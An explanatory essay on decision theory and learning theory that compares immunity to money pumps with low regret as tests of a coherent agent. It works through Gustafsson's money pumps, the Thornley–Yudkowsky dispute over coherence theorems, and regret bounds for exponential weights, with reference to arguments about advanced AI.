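# Low regret and immunity to money pumps as definitions of a coherent agent

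## Two definitions of a coherent agent

In decision theory and machine learning, an agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a shopper, a firm, a weather forecaster or a trading program. Researchers often want to judge whether an agent's choices are consistent without first deciding what it ought to want, and they have two established ways to do so. Philosophers and economists usually ask whether anyone could exploit the agent. They call it coherent if no sequence of trades, each of which it would accept, leaves it paying for something it could have kept for free. Computer scientists who study learning usually look at performance instead. Over a long run of decisions, a good agent should collect nearly as much as it would have by sticking to the best single option. The shortfall is called its regret.

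Both tests now appear in arguments about how advanced AI systems will behave. Immunity to money pumps is a test of an agent's preferences, while low regret is a test of its results, so it isn't obvious how far the two agree on which agents are coherent.

### Preferences, utility and the money pump

A traveller prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. Starting in San Francisco, she pays $15 for a taxi to Berkeley, another $15 to go on to San Jose, and a third $15 to return to San Francisco. She has spent $45 to end up where she started, and her preferences give her no reason to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tells this story without the fares in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) and credits it to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro's version, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses Memphis, New York and Chicago.

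The three taxi rides form a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson requires that the agent know in advance what series of offers it faces, a condition that will be important later. Losing money to somebody who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality, but it looks much worse if you knew the whole scheme. Preferences that no money pump can exploit have money-pump coherence.

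A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. No utility function fits the traveller's preferences. It would have to give Berkeley a higher number than San Francisco, San Jose a higher number than Berkeley, and San Francisco a higher number than San Jose, so San Francisco's number would have to be larger than itself. If she instead preferred San Jose to San Francisco, a utility function could give San Jose 10, Berkeley 6 and San Francisco 0. Doubling all three numbers, or adding a thousand to each, would leave the preferences they represent unchanged.

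The sizes of the gaps start to matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that an unreliable driver offers her an even chance of reaching San Jose and an even chance of never leaving San Francisco. The expected utility of the offer is the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. A certain ride to Berkeley is worth 6, so she should take that. In general, for a gamble X that yields outcome o with probability p(o),

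EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o), summed over all the outcomes o.

An expected-utility maximiser always picks an option for which this sum is highest. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, describes the procedure. The agent lists its possible actions, uses its beliefs to work out the likely consequences of each, computes each action's expected utility and takes the action with the highest. It then observes what happened and revises its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities in light of evidence.

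Nobody has to carry out this arithmetic to count as an expected-utility maximiser. It is enough that the agent's preferences have the right pattern, which decision theorists describe with a short list of axioms. Gustafsson uses four:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
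- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of X to the same gamble with Y in X's place.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

If an agent's preferences over gambles with finitely many outcomes satisfy all four axioms, the agent ranks those gambles exactly as the formula above does for some utility function. The best-known form of this theorem goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Money-pump arguments are meant to show why an agent should obey the axioms in the first place, by describing a losing series of trades for an agent that breaks one.

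An inconsistent agent, then, is one whose choices break at least one axiom. Whether they do depends on how we describe the outcomes, as the taxi story shows. *Consistencies as meta preferences*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that somebody might live in Berkeley, work in San Francisco and like weekends in San Jose. That person travels the same triangle every week and wastes nothing. "Berkeley on a Tuesday night" and "Berkeley on a Saturday" are different outcomes for her, and her preferences over these more detailed outcomes contain no cycle. Gustafsson handles this by defining a final outcome to include everything the agent cares about. That is reasonable in a philosophical argument, but an observer who sees only the taxi receipts can't tell from them what the passenger cares about.

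A Dutch book is a money pump that exploits inconsistent beliefs. Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 60% chance that the Bay Bridge is open and a 70% chance that it is closed, and will buy or sell bets at the prices she considers fair. A bookmaker sells her a ticket that pays $1 if the bridge is open, for 60 cents, and another that pays $1 if it is closed, for 70 cents. She spends $1.30 and collects exactly $1 whether or not the bridge is open. If her two probabilities had summed to 90%, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for 90 cents and collected the $1 himself. She is safe from both schemes only if her probabilities sum to 1. Yudkowsky, who uses the same 60% and 70% for a coin, admits that no sensible bookmaker buys and sells at a single price. He treats the bets as shorthand for a longer argument that assumes only that the agent wants more of a good thing rather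 than less.

The Dutch book argument is older than the money pump. Gustafsson traces it to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose essay appeared in 1931. The money pump dates from 1955, when Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published a paper on the theory of value that included a story they credited to Norman Dalkey. A job candidate, Mr. S, can become a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He would give up $500 in salary to rise one rank, but not $1,000 to rise two, so he prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The department head exploits this cycle by collecting a bribe for every switch.

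The three men probably did not mean this as an argument that circular preferences are irrational because they cost money. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, reads the bribes as a monetary illustration of an inconsistency already present, and here she agrees with Gustafsson, whom she otherwise criticises. The name "money pump" came ten years later, in a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips. Later writers thus turned the loss of money from a symptom of incoherence into the test for it.

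### Payoffs, comparators and regret

Regret, in the technical sense, is the total an agent would have scored by always choosing the single option that turned out best, minus the total it did score. Suppose a commuter drives to work on 100 mornings, by the bridge or by the tunnel, and scores 1 for each day he arrives on time and 0 otherwise. He switches between the two routes and is on time on 64 days. Afterwards he learns that he would have been on time on 70 days if he had always taken the bridge and on 55 if he had always taken the tunnel. His regret is 70 − 64 = 6.

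Write uₜ(a) for the payoff of action a in round t, and aₜ for the action that the agent took in that round. After n rounds the agent's regret is

R(n) = maxₐ [u₁(a) + u₂(a) + … + uₙ(a)] − [u₁(a₁) + u₂(a₂) + … + uₙ(aₙ)].

The first bracket is the total of the best fixed action, chosen in hindsight, and the second is what the agent got. Researchers call the difference external regret. Some divide it by n to get regret per round, as Hartline (2026) does in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. Regret can be negative. If the commuter had guessed the traffic well and arrived on time on 75 days, his regret would be −5, because he would have done better than either fixed route.

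Regret compares an agent's losses with those of a strategy or set of strategies called the comparator. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, explain the comparator's purpose with an example. An engineer sells a client a sophisticated decision algorithm and doesn't want the client to complain a year later that a simple policy would have lost less. The regret measure depends on which simple policies the client may cite. If these are fixed actions, the client can complain only that the algorithm should have stuck to one action, such as taking the bridge every day. Under swap regret, a stricter measure, the client can also complain that every time the algorithm bought IBM, it should have bought Microsoft.

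No agent can guarantee that it will do nearly as well as the best possible sequence of choices, which for a commuter means the right route on each separate morning. Blum and Mansour prove this with an adversary who sees the probabilities with which the agent chooses among N actions. Each round, the adversary assigns a loss of 0 to the agent's least likely action and a loss of 1 to every other. The least likely action has a probability of at most 1/N, so the agent's expected loss is at least 1 − 1/N per round, while the perfect sequence loses nothing. A commuter with two routes would expect to lose on at least half of all mornings, whatever his method. A standard that no agent can guarantee to meet is not much use, so theorists compare the agent with weaker comparators, usually fixed actions.

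Low regret is much easier to achieve when the agent is compared with fixed actions. The usual requirement is sublinear regret, which means that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so regret per round goes to zero. Suppose total regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds. It is 10 after 100 rounds, 100 after 10,000 and 1,000 after a million, so regret per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001. An agent that keeps losing a tenth of a point per round has the same total regret after 100 rounds, but 100,000 after a million. Simple algorithms achieve square-root growth whatever payoffs the environment produces. One example is exponential weights, which chooses each action with probability proportional to an exponential function of its past payoffs.

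The statistician James Hannan published the first result of this kind in 1957. His mathematics covers strategies for picking the best forecaster (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010, *A Conversation with James Hannan*). In Hannan's setting, a player meets the same game repeatedly and at each stage plays a smoothed version of the best reply to the opponent's past moves. Hannan measured the player's average regret, which is the player's average loss minus the average loss of the best fixed reply to the opponent's whole record. Few people took in the details, possibly because of the paper's cryptic style, and computer scientists rediscovered its significance in the 1990s. A strategy is now called "Hannan consistent" if its average regret does not stay above zero in the long run. The term could mislead here, because it refers to results over time and implies nothing about consistent preferences.

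### What each standard needs

To apply the money-pump standard, one needs the agent's preferences and a list of trades that somebody could offer. The trades don't have to take place, so the traveller's three preferences fail the standard even if she never acts on them. The standard doesn't need an outside score, because it measures the loss by the agent's own preferences. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. She has the same number of oranges as before and three fewer apples, so if she likes apples at all, she would have done better not to trade. This is true however many apples an orange is worth.

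The regret standard requires a record of payoffs, including those of actions the agent did not take, and someone must choose what counts as a payoff and which comparator to use. It does not require any information about the agent's preferences. If the commuter drives over the bridge for the view and does not care about punctuality, his regret of 6 is still correct, but it measures something that does not matter to him.

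The standards also treat ignorance differently. Under Gustafsson's condition, a loss doesn't count against an agent if it lost because it lacked information. Regret includes such losses, since it compares the agent with the best fixed action, which is known only after the rounds are over. Low regret is still a reasonable demand because a single fixed action is a weak comparator and the agent has many rounds in which to learn.

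The two definitions also differ in whether the size of a loss matters. An agent that can be money-pumped is incoherent even if it would lose only one cent, whereas regret is a matter of degree, and a small amount is usually good enough. They also differ in which situations count. An agent fails the money-pump standard if there is any possible situation in which it would pay for nothing. A regret standard can apply to just the environment the agent actually met, or it can require a guarantee of sublinear regret in every environment.

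Writers on AI have used both definitions. Omohundro argues that an agent can be exploited if it does not behave as if it maximised expected utility. Competition and natural selection gradually remove the weaknesses that get exploited, he argues, and an AI able to rewrite itself would also remove weaknesses that nobody is exploiting yet, when doing so does not take too many resources. Yudkowsky is a little more guarded. He thinks that if we cannot see a very capable machine defeating its own aims, expected utility is the natural default description of how it will look to us, but he says his demonstrations are informal arguments and not proofs. Elliott Thornley objects in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions which may well be false. Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic research on AI alignment belongs to the regret tradition,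 starts from properties that an intelligent agent's algorithm should satisfy, most often some kind of bound on regret.

Hartline calls the absence of regret "in a sense a lower bound on rationality", because a player who best-responds to what the others are doing also has no regret. The low-regret agents therefore include the rational ones and presumably many more. But "rational" here means responding well to the environment as it is, so Hartline's remark does not imply that an agent who maximises expected utility on badly wrong beliefs will have low regret.

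This leaves open how the two standards are related, which also leaves a good part of the argument about AI unsettled. Does low regret force an agent to maximise expected utility? Can an agent still have low regret if it has circular preferences or violates some other axiom of consistency? If an AI system meets either standard, what can we infer about its goals?

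## What money-pump arguments prove, and what they assume

In Gustafsson's version of the story of Mr. S, the job candidate with circular preferences, the dean charges $20 for each change of contract. Mr. S goes from full professor to assistant, from assistant to associate and from associate back to full, and ends up $60 poorer.

This money pump works only on somebody who treats each offer as though it were the last. Suppose Mr. S knows that the dean will make these three offers and then stop. He can use backward induction, working out what he would do at the final choice and reasoning back from there to the first. If he held the associate contract, he would pay to exchange it for the full professorship. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him a full professor who has paid $60. He would rather be an assistant professor who has paid $20, so he will refuse the second offer. He now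 knows that accepting the first offer will make him an assistant professor for $20. He prefers that to keeping the full professorship, so he accepts the first offer and pays only once.

### An exploiter who asks for the money first

Gustafsson and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz found a money pump that works on people who think ahead. The dean first asks Mr. S for $20 to go away. If Mr. S refuses, the dean will offer him the associate professorship in exchange for the full one, free of charge. If he refuses that too, the dean will offer him the assistant professorship on the same terms, and will make no more offers after that.

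Mr. S reasons backward from the last offer. He would accept it, because he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. Refusing the associate professorship would therefore make him an assistant professor, which he likes less than being an associate, so he would accept the associate professorship. This means that if he refused to pay at the start, he would become an associate professor. He would rather be a full professor, even one who is $20 poorer, so he pays the dean to go away, although he could have kept the same contract for nothing by saying no three times.

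The argument requires Mr. S to know all the offers in advance and reason backward from the last. If he prefers one contract to another, he must still prefer it when it comes with some small fee. It must be irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. Finally, what it is rational for him to choose at any point must depend only on the options still open to him, not on what he refused earlier. Gustafsson calls this last premise Decision-Tree Separability.

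Many critics reject separability. They say a resolute agent makes a plan at the start and keeps to it, so Mr. S could resolve to refuse every offer and remain a full professor without paying anything. Gustafsson asks what would happen when the dean made the last offer. If Mr. S still preferred the assistant professorship, he would have to choose against his preference after his reasons for making the plan had ceased to apply. If he had stopped preferring it, he would no longer have circular preferences, and the argument against them would have succeeded. He might instead have come to value sticking to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson considers that an irrational thing to care about. This last answer takes away some of the appeal of money-pump arguments, which are attractive partly because they seem to let people want whatever they like, and Gustafsson acknowledges that it departs from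 a purely formal theory.

### Options that an agent can't compare

Completeness is harder to defend, because an agent who violates it doesn't trade in a circle. In an example from *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), a shopper compares a basket of 3 apples and 4 oranges with a basket of 1 apple and 7 oranges, and prefers neither. She may be indifferent between them. We can test this by improving one basket slightly, say by adding a dollar. If she was indifferent, she will now prefer the improved basket. If she still has no preference, she has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap, and *AI Agents and Hard Choices* describes the two baskets as incommensurable.

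The baskets are A and B, and A− is basket A with a dollar less. The shopper prefers A to A−, but she can't rank either of them against B. She owns A, and an exploiter offers her B for A, then A− for B. Her preferences allow both trades, and if she makes both, she has lost a dollar for nothing. But her preferences don't require either trade, so she might keep A or stop at B, and then the exploiter gains no money.

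Gustafsson's stronger pump uses four offers. The shopper can first pay $1 to keep A and end the matter. If she refuses, she can pay $2 to keep A. If she refuses again, the exploiter offers her B for A, and if she declines that, he offers her B less $1 for A. She can't compare A with a slightly worse B, so she could go either way at the last offer. Refusing B at the third offer might therefore leave her with B less $1, and could not get her anything she prefers to B, so she would take B. At the second offer, her choice would then be between A less $2 and B, and again she could go either way. Refusing the first offer might therefore cost her $2, and could not get her anything she prefers to A less $1, so she pays the $1.

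This reasoning assumes a rule of precaution, under which she should avoid situations where she might reasonably choose something worse than she could have now, unless she might also end up with something better. The rule is odd because she will make the later choices herself and could keep A for free by refusing all four offers.

Gustafsson derives the rule from the simpler pump with two trades. If the shopper exchanges A for B and then B for A−, she has lost a dollar for nothing, so at least one of the exchanges was irrational. The second wasn't, because A was gone by then and she has no preference between B and A−. So the first exchange was irrational. Whether it was rational can't depend on what she did afterwards, so it was irrational even if she would have stopped at B. Gustafsson accepts this even for a shopper who is certain that she would stop at B. Anyone who finds it hard to believe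 has a reason to doubt separability, because the derivation fails if the loss of A can still count against choosing A−. Gustafsson also has to assume that if a small loss on one side leaves a gap open, some small loss on the other side does too.

### Transitivity, independence and continuity

The classic money pump exploits agents whose strict preferences form a cycle. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that this does not fully defend transitivity, because an agent can violate it in other ways. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so is indifferent within each pair. She can tell one lump from three, however, and prefers three. Since this is her only strict preference, she has no cycle of strict preferences for a money pump to exploit.

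Gustafsson constructs one by offering her gambles. A roll of a die decides which cup she gets:

| Gamble | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Y | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Z | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

On a 1 or 2, gamble X gives her three lumps and Y gives her one. On any other roll, the cups from X and Y taste the same to her. X is sometimes better and never worse, so she should prefer it to Y by a dominance rule, which is the argument's extra premise. By the same rule she should prefer Y to Z and Z to X, so the upfront pump works on her. Gustafsson doesn't need to assume completeness here, but he does for a different failure of transitivity, in which an agent prefers P to Q and Q to R but can't compare P with R.

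A person who can't rank a career in law against a career as a clarinettist may have no ranking, or it may be indeterminate which ranking they have. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson argues that this difference is crucial for the transitivity pump.

For independence, he considers someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The example is a simplified version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, and many people have preferences like these. They violate independence because each option in the second pair is a two-in-three chance of getting the matching option in the first.

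Suppose she holds a ticket that gives her a two-in-three chance of tossing a coin for $3 million. An exploiter asks for $100 to leave her alone. If she refuses and the ticket wins her the coin toss, he will offer her $1 million in place of the toss. She knows she would accept, so refusing to pay would turn her ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She likes that less than the original ticket, even after paying $100 to keep it, so she pays. Whatever happens, she is $100 poorer than if she had refused both offers.

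This pump needs no premises beyond those of the upfront pump, but it only rules out reversing a strict preference when the options become parts of larger gambles. Expected utility theory needs the stronger axiom, which also rules out becoming indifferent between the options or unable to compare them. To defend that axiom, Gustafsson uses completeness, transitivity and another dominance rule.

Gustafsson's defence of continuity is only "almost a money-pump argument". Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one and one candy bar to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. An exploiter can charge this person a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in the odds, but can't be sure of giving nothing in return. Gustafsson mentions a rule called stochastic leximin, which minimises the chance of the worst outcome, breaks ties by the next worst, and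 so on. It satisfies the other three axioms, and an agent who follows it can't be pumped for a sure loss, but no utility function represents it in the required way. So even if we grant all his premises, an unexploitable agent need not maximise expected utility.

### Representation theorems and the complete class theorem

Writers on AI often cite theorems to support the link between exploitation and expected utility. The converse of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also holds, so if an agent breaks any of the four axioms, no utility function represents its preferences by expected utility. The theorem takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem has the same form, but it starts from choices among actions with uncertain results and constructs the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities. Both theorems describe the preferences of an agent that obeys the axioms. Neither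 involves trades or losses, so they don't show whether an agent that breaks an axiom is worse off for it.

The complete class theorem has more to do with losses. It concerns policies, rules for choosing actions in light of observations. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. In the simplest setting, where there are finitely many states and actions and the agent may randomise, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the states.

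For example, a street vendor must decide what to sell before she knows the weather. Umbrellas are worth 10 to her in rain and 0 in sun, ice cream 0 in rain and 10 in sun, and newspapers 4 in either. If she tosses a coin to choose between umbrellas and ice cream, she can expect 5 whatever the weather, so the coin toss dominates newspapers. No probability of rain makes newspapers her best choice. If newspapers were worth 6, nothing would dominate them, and they would be best whenever the chance of rain was between 40% and 60%.

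We can see why this works in general by plotting each policy as a point, with its payoff in rain on one axis and its payoff in sun on the other. The available policies, including the random ones, fill a polygon. An undominated policy lies on the polygon's upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the polygon without cutting through it. The line's slope determines the relative weights of rain and sun. Scaled to sum to 1, these weights are the probabilities we wanted.

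But we can't plot the points without a number for every outcome. To derive the probabilities, the theorem assumes a utility function, and therefore that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives a related example, in which a hospital administrator called Robert can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could save more lives for less money. If no rearrangement of his budget would save more lives, he spends as though he put a consistent price on a life, apart from complications with options too large for his remaining budget. Yudkowsky extends this to a Robert who values children's lives more than old people's. Either some consistent set of relative values fits his spending, or he could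 have saved more people in one group without losing any in another. This shows that we can find values to fit one efficient budget, but not that Robert had those values beforehand or will use them next year.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley objects to the popular claim that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies if we can't represent it as maximising expected utility. He argues that no theorem shows this. The representation theorems aren't about dominance, and the complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Dutch book arguments are about sure losses, but they constrain only beliefs. Money-pump arguments derive the claim by adding premises, and he thinks at least one of those premises is probably false.

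He challenges the argument for completeness. He proposes that an agent with incomplete preferences follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes strictly less than an option it has already turned down.

The shopper with the two baskets can follow this policy. When the exploiter offers her B for A, she may accept or refuse, and either way she ends up with A or B. If she accepts, she has turned down A, so she won't later exchange B for A−. In the pump with four offers, she refuses to pay $1, which rules out paying $2. If she then takes B, she has lost nothing. If she refuses B, she can't accept B with a dollar less, so she keeps A. She can foresee this at the first offer, so she has no reason to pay.

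Thornley also proves that the policy never makes an agent choose against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it reasons backward. Suppose the policy forbids the shopper to choose X, because she turned down W and prefers W to X, so only Y remains. She cannot prefer X to Y. If she did, then by transitivity she would also prefer W to Y. Both X and Y would be worse than W, and she would have foreseen this and chosen W.

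The policy doesn't help Mr. S. If he refuses to pay the dean and then refuses the associate professorship, the policy forbids him to accept the assistant professorship at the end, because he prefers the associate post he turned down. That leaves him with the full professorship, even though he prefers the assistant one. The policy therefore requires him to choose against his preference, which it never requires of the shopper.

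Gustafsson considers a similar rule, under which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He admits that this would block the pump for completeness if rationality required it. He denies that it does, because he sees nothing irrational in departing from a plan when one has no preference between the options that remain. His question is whether a rational agent must have complete preferences. Thornley asks instead whether an agent without them will lose out, so he only needs a capable agent to be able to follow the rule and keep its money. The shopper example shows that such an agent need not lose out.

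Yudkowsky replied that he could prove the missing theorem himself. To get transitivity, he would charge the agent a penny for each trade around a cycle. To get completeness, he would swap any two goods the agent couldn't compare in whichever direction helped the pump, since an agent with no preference shouldn't object. He would then use the complete class theorem for the rest of the proof.

Thornley replied that the penny trades rule out only cyclic preferences, and transitivity requires more. An agent could prefer P to Q and Q to R but have a preferential gap between P and R, which violates transitivity without creating a cycle. An agent that follows his policy also does object to some swaps. Yudkowsky complained that a rock can't be dominated either, because it wants nothing. Unlike a rock, the shopper prefers A to A−, and she never ends up with A−.

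An exploiter could offer the agent a free choice between P and R. If the agent picks R, the exploiter sells it Q for a penny and then P for another penny. The agent has then paid two cents for P, which it could have had for nothing. Thornley replies that an agent with foresight would see that choosing R leads to P less two cents, and would choose P at the start. This assumes the agent knows the offers in advance. He later became less convinced that this assumption is reasonable when predicting what advanced AI systems will do, and conceded that the pump seems to work without it. That concession is significant because few agents ever know all the offers they will receive.

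John Wentworth and David Lorell also defend completeness, in *Why Not Subagents?*. Wentworth had earlier described an agent that prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom pizza when it has mushroom, so it never trades in either direction, and he had seen nothing wrong with it. The essay retracts this and claims that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. For example, if the agent has mushroom and could trade it for anchovy, then trade the anchovy for mushroom plus a dollar, it refuses the first trade and misses the dollar. Thornley replied that the fault lies in the agent's short-sighted rule for deciding when to trade, and that an agent with the same incomplete preferences could use a better rule.

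Petersen sides with Thornley in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), which presents theorems on how agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies. The main worry about such proposals is that an agent's past choices may gradually remove its freedom to choose either option when it prefers neither, an effect called trammelling. Once the shopper has exchanged A for B, she treats B as better than A−, although she has no such preference. After enough choices, she might behave just like someone with complete preferences. One reader objected that Petersen's proposal merely moves all the trammelling to the beginning.

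Yudkowsky is partly right about how the shopper's behaviour looks in retrospect. Suppose we describe her as two people who must agree before she counts as having a preference. One ranks A above A− and A− above B, and the other ranks B above A and A above A−. She ends up with A or B, each of which is the favourite of one of the two people, so an observer who sees only the final basket could always take her for an agent with complete preferences. Her preferences are still incomplete, though, and before she chose, the observer couldn't have known whether she would look like an agent who prefers A or one who prefers B.

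The philosopher Adam Bales has since challenged the wider argument about AI. According to Harris's summary of his paper, Bales rejects three claims, including that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility.

### What remains of the axioms

Some of Gustafsson's results don't depend on completeness, and Thornley's policy doesn't undermine them. The table assumes the premises of the upfront pump: foresight, backward induction, willingness to pay and separability. The exception is the last column, which drops separability and lets the agent remember what it turned down.

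| Requirement | Further premises | Can memory prevent the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| No circle of strict preferences | None | Only if the agent chooses against a preference |
| No circle that mixes preference and indifference | A dominance rule for gambles | Only if the agent chooses against a preference |
| No strict reversal of preference inside larger gambles | None | Only if the agent chooses against a preference |
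| Completeness | The rule of precaution, and an assumption about small losses | Yes |
| Full transitivity | Completeness, and a dominance rule | Yes, where the failure involves a gap |
| Full independence | Completeness, transitivity and a dominance rule | Yes, where the failure involves a gap |
| Continuity | The other three axioms, and a ban on near-exploitation | There is no sure loss to prevent |

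An agent can therefore be unexploitable and still fall well short of maximising expected utility. Its preferences may still have considerable structure. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) drops completeness from a standard list of axioms and shows that the agent's preferences are then represented by a set of expected utilities, rather than the single one that suffices when preferences are complete. The two people who stand in for the shopper are a small example of such a set.

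According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), one theoretical tradition relaxes completeness and keeps transitivity, while another relaxes transitivity and keeps completeness. A model that relaxes both is mathematically possible, but nobody has put it in the standard form for choice under uncertainty or tested it against data. The paper argues that such a model is needed because departures from both axioms appear together in its experimental data.

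Even when a pump works, the argument also relies on Gustafsson's assumption that if certain preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. He describes a longer version of the dean's scheme that extracts more than $1,000,000, as long as Mr. S's preferences don't depend on pennies, but his argument doesn't need it. He doesn't claim that people with circular preferences are likely to suffer for them, and his argument would still hold if they hardly ever did.

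## What regret guarantees prove, and why expected-utility maximisers can miss them

Regret guarantees limit how much an agent can lose over many rounds, whatever the agent wants. The standard example is the guarantee for exponential weights, an algorithm that favours actions with high past payoffs.

### Exponential weights

Suppose the commuter gives the bridge and the tunnel a weight of 1 each. Every morning he picks a route at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Every evening he learns which routes would have got him to work on time, and he doubles their weights. Only the bridge is clear on the first two days, and only the tunnel on the next two.

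| Day | Clear route | Weight of bridge | Weight of tunnel | Chance that he takes the clear route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bridge | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Bridge | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | Tunnel | 4 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 4 | Tunnel | 4 | 2 | 1/3 |

He can expect to be on time on 1.7 days, the sum of the last column. He would have been on time on 2 days if he had kept to either route, so his expected regret is 0.3. The probabilities come from an example by Hartline.

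Doubling is too violent a reaction over a long run. In general, if payoffs lie between 0 and h, the agent multiplies an action's weight by (1 + ε) raised to the power u/h, where u is the action's latest payoff. The number ε is the learning rate. A small ε makes the agent steadier when payoffs are erratic but slower to pick up a good action. With k actions and n rounds, setting ε = √(ln k / n) gives

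expected total regret ≤ 2h√(n ln k).

To see why, take h = 1 and follow the sum of all the weights, which starts at k. If the agent's expected payoff in some round is r, the sum grows in that round by a factor of at most 1 + εr, which is no more than e^(εr). If the agent's expected total after n rounds is A, the sum is therefore at most k × e^(εA). But the sum can't be smaller than the weight of the best action alone, which is (1 + ε)^B if that action's total is B. Taking logarithms of both sides and using the fact that ln(1 + ε) is at least ε − ε², we get

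B − A ≤ εn + (ln k)/ε.

The chosen ε makes each term on the right equal to √(n ln k). The best action can't get far ahead of the agent, because its weight grows as it pulls ahead and the agent then picks it more often.

For payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound gives these figures:

| Actions | Rounds | Total regret at most about | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 235 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 2,355 | 0.0024 |
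| 1,000 | 10,000 | 526 | 0.053 |

With 250 times as many actions, the bound only a little more than doubles. This slow growth matters for agents that plan ahead. If an agent chooses among k options at each of H steps, there are k^H possible plans, and we can treat each plan as a single action. The logarithm of the number of plans is H ln k, which grows only in proportion to the number of steps. For example, four options at each of ten steps make 1,048,576 plans. If each plan's total payoff lies between 0 and 1, the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 745, which is √10 times the bound for a single choice among four options.

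There are many more possible plans if the agent can respond to events. Suppose it sees one of two signals after each step. A ten-step plan must then cover 1,023 situations, and the regret bound after 10,000 rounds is about 7,500. That is a weak guarantee, since the most the agent could earn is 10,000. An agent that keeps a separate weight for each plan would also run out of memory well before its plans reached ten steps. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's earlier actions don't affect payoffs in later rounds, so it doesn't cover a commuter who wrecks his car on the third day and can't drive it afterwards.

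So far the commuter has learned how both routes did, but a real commuter would usually know only about the route he took. Theorists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, and they often call the actions arms. Hartline describes a way to adapt exponential weights to this problem. If the commuter had a 20% chance of taking the tunnel, took it and arrived on time, he records a payoff of 1 / 0.2 = 5 for the tunnel. If he took the bridge, he records 0 for the tunnel. On a day when the tunnel is clear, the average recorded payoff is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1, which is correct. He must keep some minimum chance of trying each route, or the recorded payoffs could become enormous.

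This lack of information leads to high regret when there are many actions. For a version of this algorithm called Exp3, the bound on total regret is 2.63h√(nk ln k). With four actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 619. With 1,000 actions it is nearly 22,000, more than the agent could earn in total. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) proves that some algorithm keeps regret to at most √(2kn), which is 283 for four actions, though the proof doesn't construct the algorithm. No algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, because worst-case regret in bandit problems must grow at least in proportion to √(kn). For the million ten-step plans, √(2kn) falls below the number of rounds only after about two million rounds. An agent can therefore choose among many plans without a large increase in regret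 only if it can learn about plans it hasn't tried.

### What low regret implies about an agent's choices

Suppose each action has a fixed average payoff, and the best action's average is at least g higher than any other's. Each inferior action then loses at least g in expectation, so the agent can expect to play inferior actions at most (regret / g) times. With four actions, full information, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the regret is at most 2,355, so that limit is 2,355 / 0.1 = 23,550 times, or about 2.4% of rounds. An observer would see the agent choose the action with the highest expected payoff almost every time.

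This is the strongest sense in which low regret makes an agent resemble an expected-utility maximiser, and it depends on the gap and the number of rounds. After only 10,000 rounds, the same calculation limits inferior actions to 24% of rounds. If the gap is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the limit is higher than the number of rounds even after a million, so the agent could choose wrongly every time and still satisfy the guarantee.

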